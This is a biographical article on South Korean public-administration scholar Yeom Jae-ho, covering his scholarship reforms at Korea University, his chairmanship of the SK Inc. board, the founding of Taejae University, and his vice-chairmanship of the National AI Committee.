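# Yeom Jae-ho: public-administration scholar, university president and first vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Committee

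## From the study of industrial policy to the presidency of Korea University

Yeom Jae-ho (염재호, also written Jaeho Yeom) is a South Korean scholar of public administration, born in Seoul in 1955. In September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol named him vice-chair of the National AI Committee, a new presidential body that deliberates on and coordinates AI policy. Yeom had studied how governments promote high technology, run a large private university and chaired the board of a conglomerate's holding company, but he is not a computer scientist. His career gives some idea of the experience the government wanted in an outside appointee.

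His main posts:

- 1990: joins the faculty of Korea University, a leading private university in Seoul
- 2012–2014: vice-president of Korea University
- 2015–2019: president of Korea University
- From 2019: chair of the board of SK Inc.
- From 2023: first president of Taejae University, a small private university in Seoul that teaches online
- 2023: chair of the Digital New Order Council, a science ministry advisory group on rights and rules for digital society
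- April 2024: co-chair of the AI Strategy High-Level Council, the forerunner of the National AI Committee
- September 2024: vice-chair of the National AI Committee

### How Japan made policy for chips and computers

Yeom finished his first degree at Korea University in 1978, took a master's in public administration there, and received a doctorate in political science from Stanford University in 1989. The dates come from Waseda University's *顕彰状* (2018), the citation for an honorary doctorate of laws that the Tokyo university gave him that September. The biographies disagree about which college awarded his first degree. Waseda's citation names the College of Political Science and Economics, while Taejae AI Forum's *Jaeho Yeom*, a biography from the university he now heads, names the public administration department of the College of Law. The College of Law is more likely, since that biography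 comes from his own institution and Financial News' *Beyond Using AI to Becoming 'AI Natives'... Start by Changing University Education* (2026) agrees with it. He is now an honorary professor in the College of Political Science and Economics, which may have caused the confusion.

His doctoral research dealt with Japanese industrial policy for high technology, according to *Jaeho Yeom*, a Shanghai Forum speaker biography from his years as president. Industrial policy is a government's effort to build up chosen industries, for instance through subsidies, protection from imports or jointly funded research. Japan was the obvious country to study because its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had overseen the country's rise in electronics, and other governments wanted to know how much officials had contributed to it.

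As a visiting researcher at Hitotsubashi University's Institute of Business Research, Yeom studied how MITI arrived at its policies for semiconductors and the computer industry. Such research examines which officials proposed a programme, what the companies wanted and whose version prevailed, rather than judging the programme by its sales, as an economist might. Yeom's paper for a conference in Kyoto, *Economic Reform and Government-Business Relations in Korea*, addresses a related question about his own country from a comparative perspective.

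His later studies dealt with how to manage research. The Shanghai Forum lists six from 2008 to 2011. One concerned the effectiveness of private R&D funds. Two were for the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, an agency that evaluates state research programmes, with one on the role and management of public research institutes and one on the management of "R&D mega projects". Others dealt with machinery research and with the testing of food and drugs. Work of this sort involves an old problem in public administration. When a state funds research whose results nobody can specify in advance, it has to decide how much freedom to give the researchers and what evidence justifies further funding.

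The six studies deal with the offices, budgets and reviews through which a government backs a technology, though none deals with artificial intelligence. Yeom could later speak as a specialist on that part of AI policy. He had also seen a good deal of how other countries backed technologies, through visiting posts at Tsukuba, Griffith and Peking universities and a fellowship at the University of Brighton's centre for innovation management. A career summary published with a March 2023 interview in the Asia Business Daily dates his books to 1994, 1997, 2004 and 2018. A Tokyo publisher released the third, and the Korean publisher Nanam released the last.

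### Committees and evaluations

While publishing this research, Yeom rose through Korea University's administration. He directed its institute for government studies from 2002 to 2004 and handled planning and the budget from 2003 to 2005. He headed its international research institute until 2006 and was vice-president for administration and external affairs from 2012 to 2014. He was therefore already familiar with the university's finances when he became its president.

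His government work followed a similar line and often involved evaluation. In 2011 he chaired the education ministry's committee for evaluating educational institutions, and in 2014 and 2015 the finance ministry's equivalent committee for public institutions. From 2012 to 2015 he also chaired the committee that oversaw the postal service. Waseda also lists advisory seats at the foreign ministry and the National Election Commission, among others. By 2018 he chaired the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee and sat on a panel advising the National Assembly on the budget. The Shanghai Forum also lists him as an expert member of a presidential commission on science and technology policy and as chairman of the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies.

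Yeom sat on many committees, but an advisory seat is weak evidence of influence, and the biographies do not record what he advised or whether any minister followed his advice. The evaluation posts are stronger evidence, because the chair of an evaluation committee has to judge working organisations and defend the result.

He was also president of the Korean Association for Policy Studies in 2007 and headed the Korean Association for Contemporary Japanese Studies from 2008. The Asia Business Daily names the Korean Association for Public Administration, a separate body, in place of the policy studies association. Policy studies is almost certainly right, because Waseda and the Shanghai Forum independently give it with the year 2007, and the newspaper's English text is an AI-assisted translation. According to the Taejae AI Forum, the state awarded him the Order of Service Merit, a decoration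 for public service, in 2013 and again in 2019.

### President of Korea University, 2015–2019

Yeom became the university's nineteenth president in March 2015. In an interview the following year, The Worldfolio's *Korea University looks to nurture ‘pioneering intellectuals’* (2016), he argued that Korean universities had served the country well in the twentieth century, when it was catching up with the industrial leaders and needed specialists for large manufacturing companies. Now jobs were increasingly at start-ups and smaller firms, he argued, but students were still memorising. Finnish pupils also do very well in PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, but he thought they learned out of curiosity, while Korean pupils treated learning as labour. He also cited a colleague's estimate that a student accumulates two megabytes of knowledge in four years, when Wikipedia alone held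 more than forty gigabytes. From this rhetorical comparison he concluded that students should spend less time absorbing lectures and more on discussion, projects and travel, an idea that lay behind most of what he tried at Korea University.

Yeom's best-documented reform concerned scholarships. In October 2015 he told reporters that the university would stop awarding scholarships for high grades from the first semester of 2016. No other Korean university had done this, according to Metro Shinmun's *Korea University "Scholarships for outstanding students will be abolished"*. He wanted to keep poorer students from neglecting or abandoning their studies to earn a living. The new scheme had three parts, called "freedom", "justice" and "truth". The university set aside 3.5 billion won for the "freedom" scholarships, which paid for student self-government and campus jobs, and 20 billion won for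 the "justice" scholarships, which went to students short of money.

The university still took merit into account when awarding scholarships, but it now paid for study that students were about to do. Yeom described to The Worldfolio a scholarship for intensive Chinese, open to a hundred students from any department except Chinese. They studied six hours a day for four weeks in Seoul and four in Beijing or Shanghai, and the university paid for tuition, flights and lodging. He called them a select and highly motivated group.

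Metro Shinmun soon reported a growing dispute over whether students would lose their motivation. Two years later, Pak and Shin (2017), in *Universities reduce merit scholarships for need-based*, gathered student opinion for the newspaper of Ewha Womans University. A second-year student at Korea University thought the intentions were good but wanted more discussion beforehand, and she pointed out that only grade-based awards had been open to students of every income. Pak and Shin also found a weakness in need-based aid generally. The state sorts students into ten tiers by family income and wealth, but its records missed some income from self-employment, so some students in need got nothing while others received aid they should not have. A student at Sogang University, which was about to follow Korea University's example, had trouble paying her fees but did not qualify for need-based aid.

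The figures for the change's first year come second-hand from *장학금을 둘러싼 세 가지 장면* (2018), a column in Ulsan Maeil Shinmun that relays a report in the national daily JoongAng Ilbo. The share of students receiving low-income scholarships rose by 140 per cent in a year. Students in the lower five income brackets paid no tuition, the poorest received 300,000 won a month, including during holidays, and campus jobs paid one and a half times the former rate. Low-income students cut back on part-time work, and some used their better grades to apply for exchange programmes. The rise in recipients is credible, since there was money to fund it, but the evidence for an effect on grades comes from students' own accounts, with no comparison group.

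Korea University's *성적우수장학금 지급 내규* (2024) restored grade-based scholarships on 1 March 2024, under Yeom's second successor. They had been gone for eight years, five of them after Yeom left office. The new awards cover all, half or 30 per cent of tuition, based on the previous semester's grades. They were still running in January 2026, when the business school issued Korea University's *성적우수장학금 선발 안내* (2026), a notice explaining how it selects recipients. The university no longer follows Yeom's principle that good marks should earn no money, though this does not by itself mean that aid for poorer students shrank.

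Yeom wanted to loosen classroom rules too. He told The Worldfolio that there was no need to record every student's attendance at every class or to watch examinations so strictly. He proposed halving the sixteen-week semester and doubling weekly teaching from three hours to six, which would keep the total at 48 hours and free students and professors to travel or take up internships. He also favoured the "flipped class", in which students watch the lecture at home and solve problems in class with their professor and one another.

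By November 2018 several of these changes were in force. In a self-evaluation signed by Yeom, Korea University (2018) listed flexible semesters and optional attendance checks among its new practices. It also mentioned a move to absolute grading, which marks students against a fixed standard instead of by their rank in the class. The university told its departments to keep analysing the effects of the changes but did not report any.

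The class sizes in Korea University's self-evaluation fit badly with Yeom's plan for a university of discussion. The government scored class sizes with an index that gives a weight of 0.5 to the share of classes with up to 50 students, 0.3 to those with 51 to 100, 0.2 to those with 101 to 200, and nothing to larger ones. A university with no class above 50 students would get the maximum score of 0.5, though even 50 is large for the discussion Yeom wanted. Korea University averaged 0.443 over three years, against 0.475 for all universities, and marked class size as needing improvement.

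The administration dropped two further plans before they took effect. In 2015 it wanted to create a unit for "future convergence", or interdisciplinary, education and considered adjusting student quotas to make room for it. After long discussion, it left the quotas unchanged in light of opinion within the university. In 2016 it tried to tighten the rules on retaking courses but gave up after talks with students.

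This is the administration's own account, written for a government assessment that scored universities on participation and communication and could lead to a recommendation to cut enrolment. Korea University therefore had reason to present a defeat as consultation. Still, the pattern is plausible. Yeom had told The Worldfolio that he wanted to change the university "in a very aggressive manner", and he succeeded where the central administration controlled the money or could simply relax a rule. He failed where departments might have had to give up places or students might have had to accept stricter terms.

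Yeom continued an international expansion that others had begun. The university had started its push for English-language teaching in 2003, the year he took charge of planning and the budget, and by 2016 English courses had risen from 11 to 40 per cent of the total. As president he led the founding of a consortium linking East Asian universities with Nordic and Benelux ones, whose first members included Waseda. He also planned to recruit 200 undergraduates and 300 graduate students from Latin America, which he expected to become a major economic power within twenty or thirty years. In September 2016 the university ranked 98th in the QS world ranking, the first comprehensive private university in South Korea to enter the top hundred. Yeom had been in office for eighteen months, so his predecessors deserve a good part of the credit.

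As part of the change in teaching, the university broke ground in November 2016 for SK Future Hall, a building with 106 laboratories and group-study rooms and separate desks for individual work. Korea University intended it for independent study and free discussion. Construction took three years, and by the time the building opened, Yeom had moved to a post at SK, the company it is named after.

### The board of SK Inc.

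SK Inc. is the holding company of the SK group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. In 2019 its controlling owner, Chey Tae-won, stepped down as chair of the board, and the board appointed Yeom in his place. Yeom told The Asia Business Daily in 2023 that Chey had done so to improve governance. Under Yeom the directors discussed risks and political and economic trends, evaluated the chief executive and controlled executive pay. In 2022 they also held about fifty workshops and training sessions.

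Yeom was proud of the arrangement. He said that the owner or the owner's planning office decides everything in the usual Korean conglomerate, and he likened the change at SK to George Washington's readiness to step down when people knew only kings. He had expected Chey to come to meetings with his ideas already formed, but after several meetings Chey told the board that he was not omniscient and that checks helped. Yeom did not want the directors to take over the owner's role. He said that an owner who has spent ten or twenty years in a business has had something like daily private lessons in it, and that the board's job is to point out what the owner misses. When asked whether the board had reached the ideal of autonomy, he said not completely.

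All this is the chairman's own description, and he named no decision that the directors had stopped. In *이사회 의장, 누가 맡아야 할까*, an essay for the accounting firm Samil PwC, Kim (2026) accepts that separating the chair from the chief executive can strengthen supervision, but notes that research on whether it raises a company's value is mixed. Kim argues that in Korean companies with a controlling shareholder, the separation can make little difference. The National Pension Service, a large investor in SK, opposed Chey's appointment as a director in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and took no position when he came up again in March 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Tae-won Reappointed as SK CEO at General Meeting*. Those votes concerned Chey himself and prove little about the board, though the fund still opposed him in 2022, after the board had had an outside chairman for three years.

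Yeom left as SK's chairman at some point between the March 2023 interview and March 2026, when Financial News referred to his chairmanship in the past tense. SK Inc.'s *Composition of the Board of Directors* now names Kim Seon Hee as chair, with a term as director that began in March 2024. The Taejae AI Forum introduced Yeom as both SK's chairman and vice-chair of the National AI Committee, which did not exist before September 2024. If that biography was up to date, he left in September 2024 or later. But biographies of this kind lag behind events, and the Financial News profile still called him vice-chair of the committee six months after another body had replaced it.

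## How Taejae University works under his presidency

Yeom was still chairing SK's board when he became the first president of Taejae University, which teaches online while its students live in several countries in turn. At Korea University, he had to persuade existing departments and students who might lose something if the university changed. Taejae had no departments or students before it opened, so he could put his ideas about teaching into practice from the first day, and a rich founder paid for them.

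### The founder's money and a delayed opening

Taejae's founder, Cho Chang-geol, who also started the furniture company Hanssem, provided 300 billion won. Yeom told The Asia Business Daily in March 2023 that the university could run for about ten years without financial difficulty, though he also hoped to earn money by selling courses to companies. He did not expect the university to cost much to run. It has no separate campus and no retirement age, and it can hire professors anywhere in the world without asking them to move to Seoul. Yeom likened job security to feudalism.

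Taejae had planned to open in March 2023, but the education ministry asked for improvements first. Yeom admitted that preparation had been "somewhat insufficient" and thought the request was a good thing, but he did not say what the ministry had objected to. The ministry approved the university on 20 April, and it opened that September. According to the university's press release, *Taejae University Accredited by Korean Ministry of Education* (PR Newswire, 2023), South Korea had accredited no new university for eleven years. A safer claim is that Taejae was the first new four-year cyber university in that time.

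In South Korean law, a cyber university is a degree-granting university that teaches online. Yeom complained that the existing ones record lectures for a large audience, which he called mass education. Taejae's students meet their professors live online. Lee reported in *Global cyber college Taejae University to open in September* that the university offers its online courses only to students in its dormitories. Because classes are online, students can move to another country without changing professors, who can stay at home.

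### How a class works

First-year students have no major and begin in the School of Innovation Foundations. In the second year they choose among humanities and social sciences, natural sciences, data science and AI, and business innovation. A major consists of only seven courses because Yeom wants to leave deep specialisation to graduate school and spend the undergraduate years on general abilities. He divides these into personal skills (self-directed learning, critical thinking and creativity) and social skills (communication, empathy and sustainability).

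Students study recorded material on their own before class, then meet online in groups of fewer than 20 to discuss it and solve problems with it in English. Yeom had favoured this "flipped class" at Korea University, and Taejae applies it to every course, with a cap on class size. Even languages are taught this way. Students learn them through online courses while a professor coordinates their progress, according to *How Taejae University is Building the University of the Future with AI* (2025), a summary of an interview with Yeom by the student-recruitment firm Keystone.

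Professors take 12 weeks of training. Yeom said in 2023 that they "do not teach", and at a conference in November 2026 he said he tells them, "Don't teach anything at all" (Jhoo, 2026, *University leaders call for practical AI training, commercialization*). He means that they should lead discussions instead. Students have to learn the facts from recorded material before class, so the method depends heavily on the quality of that material and on whether they study it.

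Outside class, students work in groups on "civic projects", researching a problem such as urban regeneration or climate change in the city where they are living. These projects are the main academic reason for moving students between cities.

### Where the students live

In 2023 Taejae planned for students to spend three semesters in Seoul, then one each in Tokyo, New York, Hong Kong and Moscow, and the last in Seoul. Yeom wanted them to study how Japan, the United States, China and Russia had become powers. Daum's *Taejae University to take its inaugural class to Tokyo, New York, Hong Kong, Moscow*, which covered the first entrance ceremony at the end of August 2023, still listed Moscow eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

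Russia is no longer on the route. A newsletter from the summer of 2025, Taejae University's *Global Rotations, World Research Trend, 2025 CHI Award* (2025), names China, Japan and the United States as destinations. So does 윤 (2026), *염재호 태재대 총장 “학위 주는 대학원 아닌, AI로 미래설계하는 인재양성”*, a July 2026 interview with Yeom. Neither explains the change, though the war is the obvious reason. Keystone lists Silicon Valley, New York, Shenzhen, Beijing, Tokyo and unnamed European cities. The European stays may be only a plan, since neither the newsletter nor the interview mentions them.

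The stay in Japan is the best documented. The first group went in April 2025 to Kanda University of International Studies in Chiba, next to Tokyo, and worked on local projects with Japanese students. This was on schedule, since students who had entered in September 2023 were then in their fourth semester. By November 2026, Jhoo reported, students were spending semesters in cities including Tokyo and New York and returning to Korea in their fourth year for a final project. The present route therefore starts in Seoul, includes Japan, the United States and China, and ends in Korea. It is less clear which Chinese cities, if any, have replaced Hong Kong, and in what order students visit the countries after Japan.

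### Recording every class

Yeom thinks online teaching gives Taejae an advantage over the best American universities. He told Financial News in March 2026 that Stanford and Harvard still teach mainly through lectures, and that live lectures leave no data about learning. Taejae records what each student says and for how long, analyses the record with AI and gives the student feedback. He thinks the large universities cannot easily follow because they are like aircraft carriers, too big to change their structures. He acknowledged that a few small universities abroad are trying similar things. The Korean press had already likened Taejae to one of them, Minerva University in the United States, which also teaches small online seminars to students who move between cities.

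The comparison with Stanford and Harvard is not quite fair, since any university can record a lecture. In an online class, though, each student has a separate microphone, so software can easily tell who is speaking. The size and style of the class probably matter at least as much. Students mostly sit and listen in a lecture, so a recording reveals little about them, but in a discussion among fewer than 20 people everyone should say something worth analysing.

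According to Jhoo, the software also tracks how long professors speak and how students show skills such as critical thinking. Yeom tells his professors not to teach, and the data on speaking time lets him check whether they comply. Huawei's *Taejae University redesigns education around the learner* (2025), which introduces a video interview with Yeom, adds that the analysis covers students' participation and progress and reduces teachers' administrative work. The university also uses AI interviews in admissions.

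The software can easily count speaking time, but it has to infer critical thinking from a student's words, which is much harder. Classes are in English, a second language for most of the students, so a fluent speaker might score better than a hesitant one who reasons more carefully. Students who know that their speaking time counts may also talk for the sake of talking. To check whether the scores favor fluent speakers, the university could have professors rate the same discussions without seeing the software's scores. It could also test whether the feedback helps by giving it to some classes and withholding it from others for a semester.

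Yeom cited no such test in his interviews with Financial News and Keystone. In a press release issued before it had taught any students, the university called its teaching method "very effective". Discussion may well work better than lectures, but that would not show that recording and analysing it adds anything.

Even less is known about privacy. Financial News, Keystone, Huawei and Jhoo all describe the monitoring, but none reports who can see the recordings, how long the university keeps them, whether they affect grades or whether a student can refuse to be monitored. At most universities, a student who disliked such monitoring could choose another course, but every Taejae course is online. The omission is surprising because Yeom chaired a government council on digital rights in the year the university opened.

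### Two hundred places and 32 students

Taejae had room for 100 Korean and 100 foreign students in its first year. It admitted 32, five of them foreign. Kim Tae-hee, the dean of admissions, told reporters that the university wanted to "be selective and admit talented individuals".

This can explain the shortage of Koreans but not the shortage of foreigners. About 410 people applied, only 37 of them foreign, so the university had several Korean applicants for every Korean place and chose to leave most of those places empty. Even if Taejae had accepted all 37 foreign applicants, it would have filled little more than a third of the foreign places. The university hoped that about 80 per cent of its foreign students would eventually come from the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Of the first five foreign students, two came from Vietnam and one each from Tunisia, Kazakhstan and Israel.

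Cost probably did not keep applicants away. In May 2023 the university offered to cover tuition, housing and the projects abroad for all foreign students and for Koreans in five of the state's income tiers, presumably the lower five. Daum reported that by August the university had given everyone it admitted a three-year scholarship. SchoolFinder's *Taejae University*, an entry in a Canadian school directory, lists the cost as about 20,000 dollars a year, probably Canadian, since the directory converted the figure from US dollars. The figure is rough, comes from a weak source, and is a poor guide to what students pay because the scholarships are so generous.

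Intakes have grown since then. By October 2025 Taejae was admitting about 60 students a year, 40 Korean and 20 foreign, and aimed for equal numbers of each. The university did not plan to be this small in 2023, although Keystone presents its size as a deliberate choice in favour of individual attention, and it may be one now. If Taejae admitted 60 students in each of the three years after the first, it has taken in about 210, roughly what it had room for in its first year. This estimate uses Yeom's round figures and ignores dropouts. Taejae also lets students enrol at another university at the same time, so some may be working towards a second degree elsewhere.

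In 2023 the university had 40 full-time and 60 part-time academic staff, about three for every student. A new university has to hire before it can grow, but few others could afford to start with so many staff per student. If Taejae spent Cho's gift evenly over ten years, it would have 30 billion won a year, or more than 140 million won for each of 210 students. Yeom hopes that other universities will adopt parts of the model. They would need a much cheaper version, and even good results at Taejae would not show that the cheaper version works.

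Four Taejae students won the student design competition at CHI 2025, a leading conference on how people use computers, with a wearable device for tracking and helping Alzheimer's patients who wander off. The competition drew 84 teams, some from strong universities such as Georgia Tech and University College London. The win is good evidence that Taejae has able students but weaker evidence that it teaches them well, since a university that accepts one applicant in thirteen should have able students anyway.

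In 2025, the WURI ranking of innovative universities placed Taejae 13th in the world for "empowerment-based management" and 19th both for visionary leadership and for developing and applying technology. None of these categories measures what students learn. In October 2023, less than two months after Taejae began teaching, Stephen Kosslyn, a former dean of social science at Harvard, suggested that it could lead the way for online universities. A better test will come when the first class graduates, which should be in the summer of 2027 for students who entered in September 2023 and took no time off.

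On 11 November 2026, Taejae signed an agreement with Kyung Hee University, an established university in Seoul, to share teaching experience and look for new educational models together (조, 2026, *지식 전달에서 문제 해결로”… 태재대·경희대, AI 시대 대학 교육혁신 협력*).

### A graduate school for people in work

In July 2026 Yeom announced a graduate school of AI and future strategy, due to open that September. He told 윤 that people already in work also needed retraining, and that they should start from what they know about their own field and then ask how AI could change it.

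The school offers two master's programmes. One of them, "AI convergence strategy", trains people to plan how a company or an industry adopts AI, rather than to do the engineering. It starts with one track for finance and one for culture, the arts and media content, and may add law and education later. The school's slogan for this approach is "X+AI", where X is the student's own field. 조 (2026) explains in *AI 활용을 넘어 '변화 설계'로* that students first define a problem in their own work and then design a way to use AI on it, instead of starting with the technology and looking for a use.

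"Future governance strategy" is closer to Yeom's own discipline, public administration. Students work out how governments, companies, local communities and international organisations could together tackle problems that no single ministry can handle, such as an ageing population, the depopulation of the provinces, geopolitical conflict and the spread of AI. As in the undergraduate courses, students in both programmes prepare first and then join live online discussions, which allows them to keep their jobs.

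The school probably opened on time, though the evidence is indirect. In October 2026 it was already recruiting for March 2027. In November it was offering new students 30 per cent off their first semester if a current student recommended them, according to 조 (2026), in *다시 열린 대학원 진학의 문...태재대, 청년인재 수업료 50% 장학 지원*. The offer suggests the school already had students, unless recommendations from undergraduates also counted. The size of the first class is unknown. A second round of applications for March began on 16 November, ten days after the first closed, so the school may have had places left, although universities often plan more than one round.

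Other scholarships cover half of tuition for students aged 34 or under and a fifth for those living abroad. Applicants with the best admission results pay no tuition for up to four semesters if they keep a grade average of at least 4.0, a condition much like the ones Yeom abolished at Korea University.

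## His posts in government AI policy, 2023–2025

In March 2023, while Taejae University was still waiting for permission to open, the science ministry made Yeom chair of the Digital New Order Council. This was the first of his three government posts connected with AI. Each was on a higher-ranking body than the last, but none let him decide policy on his own.

### The Digital Bill of Rights

President Yoon had called for a new "digital order" in New York in September 2022, and at Davos in January 2023 he promised a Digital Bill of Rights. The ministry set up the council to discuss it. The council seems to have had no legal basis of its own and only advisory powers. Yeom told the Asia Business Daily that about 20 experts had begun the discussions. According to the science ministry's guide to the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), the members also included organisations of older people, disabled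 people and consumers.

The council met four times. In March it discussed the problems digital technology was causing, and in May it compared American, European and other foreign rules. In July it commented on a basic direction for the charter that several state research institutes had drawn up. In September it reviewed opinions gathered from the public, and members asked for further talks so that the charter would lead to policy.

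The government announced the charter on 25 September 2023. It has 28 articles in six chapters and is based on the principles of freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Among other things, the charter calls for people to be able to use self-service kiosks without discrimination, see and delete their personal data, and rest from digital work, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*. *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* noted that the charter is not legally binding.

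Yeom's council had a modest part in the charter. Yoon had promised it before the council first met, and he presented its five principles himself in a speech that September. Its central idea, a "digital shared prosperity society", came from a research project that had been running since 2021. The researchers described four possible futures, each pairing either innovation or safety with either shared or concentrated benefits. In a survey, 62.3 per cent of the public preferred innovation with shared benefits.

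The council may have influenced some of the charter's articles. In May its members asked for more help for older and vulnerable people, and the charter has articles on access, digital literacy and alternatives to digital services. But at Harvard in April, Yoon had already called for consideration of the weak, and the ministry also consulted students, companies and university presidents. The council mainly commented on a text others had prepared and gave some civic groups a regular place in the discussion. In his foreword to the guide, Yeom stressed that these groups and the IT industry had taken part.

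Vice Minister Park Yoon-kyu said the government would follow the charter with laws on AI and digital inclusion. When reporters asked who would lead digital policy, which was spread across several ministries, he said there had been no concrete discussions yet.

### A council with the technology companies

On 4 April 2024 the science ministry launched the AI Strategy High-Level Council, co-chaired by Minister Lee Jong-ho and Yeom. Its 32 members included private experts, officials from the science, education, finance and industry ministries, and representatives of Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to invest $527 mil. to integrate AI into all sectors*. The head of the cosmetics company AmorePacific also joined, because the government wanted older industries to adopt AI too.

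This council could only make proposals. Lee (2024), in *Korean big tech firms join Korea's AI strategy council*, explained that ministries would review them and draw up plans for those they approved. The ministry created the council itself, as it had the Digital New Order Council, apparently without a founding law or decree.

At the launch the government announced 710.2 billion won for 69 AI projects that year. It wanted to raise the share of companies using AI from 28 to 40 per cent, and the share of public bodies from 55 to 80 per cent. The ministry and the consultancy Bain & Company forecast that AI could bring the economy 310 trillion won a year by 2026. They assumed that the whole economy would successfully adopt AI within two years, which was optimistic when fewer than a third of companies used it.

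The announcement coincided with the council's first meeting, so the council can hardly have produced the programme. The council planned to meet again in June, but there is little sign that it made any policy of its own. In April, the month the council began work, Yoon had revealed plans for a committee under the president. Less than six months after the council started, the ministry turned it into that committee.

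### How the National AI Committee worked

In the summer of 2024 the cabinet approved a decree that gave the new committee its legal basis and allowed it up to 45 members. The president was to be chair and choose one vice-chair from the members appointed from outside government. These members served two-year terms, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. The committee was to "deliberate and coordinate" AI policy, including research spending, data centres, regulation, ethics and the effects of AI on work and education.

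It began with 30 private members, ten ministers or officials of ministerial rank, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. With Yoon, that made 43. Five subcommittees divided the work, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024):

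| Subcommittee | Chair |
|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | Cho Sung-bae, Yonsei University |
| Industry and public sector | Go Jin, former chair of the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government |
| Talent and infrastructure | Kim Sun, Seoul National University |
| Law and regulation | Kang Min-goo, head of the law firm Doul |
| Safety and trust | Oh Hye-yeon, KAIST, a science and technology university |

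As vice-chair, Yeom was the most senior private member, but he worked part-time while still running Taejae. The ministry's summary of the decree mentioned no powers belonging to the vice-chair alone. A minister put a plan before the committee, the committee approved it, and the ministries carried it out with their own budgets. Yeom could speak for the committee and probably had some say in what it discussed, but he could not order a ministry to buy chips or change a regulation.

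Having the president as chair was supposed to make up for this, because ministries were more likely to cooperate with a committee he led. It also tied the committee to Yoon's political fortunes.

### The launch

Yoon chaired the first meeting on 26 September 2024 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the AI program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier. He promised to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers by 2027, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*. He also promised to set up a National AI Computing Center, funded jointly by the state and private investors, and to reform copyright and privacy rules so they would not obstruct innovation.

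Yeom presented the committee's "Vision and Mission". Science minister Yoo Sang-im then outlined the direction of a future national AI strategy. Companies pledged to invest 65 trillion won in AI over four years, money that neither Yeom nor the committee controlled. The presidential office's English account does not include the 65 trillion won figure.

Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the chipmaker SK Hynix, presented the private sector's investment plans and its requests to the government. SK Hynix belongs to the SK group, and Yeom apparently still chaired the board of the group's holding company, SK Inc., at the time.

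There was no agreed way to measure the goal of reaching the top three. In a later paper, the committee placed the United States and China far ahead, with South Korea in a group competing for third place with Singapore, Britain and France. It combined indices from several institutions, including Stanford and the Boston Consulting Group, to produce this ranking. A different choice of indices could change the result, so both the government and its critics could have trouble proving whether the goal had been met.

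### Martial law and the missing strategy

The committee held its first workshop on 2 December 2024. It planned to produce a national AI strategy in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year* (2024). The government had raised the AI budget from 1.4 trillion won to 1.8 trillion won for 2025. Yeom said that cooperation between the public and private sectors was "not an option but a necessity".

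Yoon declared martial law the next day. The National Assembly voted against it within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office and left the committee without an elected president to lead it. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025.

The committee's legal position nevertheless improved. On 26 December 2024 the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on promoting and regulating AI. Articles 7 and 8 cover the National AI Committee and its functions (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). The Act was not due to take effect until January 2026. From then on, the committee would no longer depend only on a decree, which a president can replace without the National Assembly's approval.

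The committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025, dealt with computing capacity. The science minister submitted the main paper, the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong AI model that it said it had trained on only about 2,000 GPU chips. Some people in the Korean industry took this as good news for a country with few chips. The ministry pointed out that in 2023 the whole of South Korea had roughly 2,000 H100s, which were then among the best GPUs. Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each.

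The plan was to obtain 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2025 and another 8,000 in a supercomputer for researchers by mid-2026. The paper explained the first number with an example in which ten companies each needed 2,000 H100s for half a year to develop their own models. Together they would need 20,000 for half a year, or 10,000 shared over a full year. The head of one company, whom the ministry did not name, had suggested almost the same thing, expecting that giving 10,000 GPUs to ten companies would produce ten DeepSeeks by the end of the year.

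The example shows how many chips ten attempts might take, but gives no reason to think they would produce ten good models. The paper identified other obstacles. South Korea produced about 2 per cent of the world's top fifth of AI researchers, and a company abroad might pay a new researcher with a doctorate three times what a Korean company would. The plan therefore included money to recruit researchers, as well as a competition to choose a few teams that would receive chips and data.

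For the longer term, the committee backed the National AI Computing Center, which was to cost about 2 trillion won and have the capacity of at least 15,000 H100s. The state and private companies would own it jointly, and the government hoped half of the center's AI chips would be Korean by 2030. Ministries were to report their progress to the committee every six months.

The work continued after Yoon's removal. On 15 April the government published a follow-up paper, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025), and proposed about 1.8 trillion won in extra spending on AI. Most of it, 1.46 trillion, was for the 10,000 GPUs. In February the ministry had estimated 0.8 trillion for that number of H100s, but the two figures may not cover the same things, since the April figure included servers and the government had not yet chosen the type of chip.

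The national strategy that the committee had promised by the end of March almost certainly never appeared. The February paper concentrated on chips, models and researchers, and left out much that a national strategy would have to cover, such as defence or AI's effects on employment. The April paper followed up the February decisions and did not refer to a separate strategy. A new government began drafting a comprehensive plan that September and did not present it as a revision of an earlier strategy. The political crisis is the most likely reason, though three months was a short time for a part-time committee to plan for every ministry.

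### The replacement of the committee

Lee Jae-myung, who had promised during his campaign to strengthen the committee, won the presidential election in June 2025. On 4 September a new decree replaced the committee with the National AI Strategy Committee. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim (2025) compared the two bodies in *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화*. The new one could have up to 50 members and three vice-chairs, and its private vice-chair worked full-time. The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined it. A new council of AI officers included vice ministers and deputy mayors.

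The new committee also had the power to set a national vision and long-term strategy, settle overlaps between ministries' AI projects, and check results. Shin & Kim described the old committee as mainly advisory. That is a little unfair, because Yeom's committee had formally approved the February plan and told ministries to report back. But the first six-month reporting period ended only about two weeks before the new decree, so his committee had almost no chance to use the reports.

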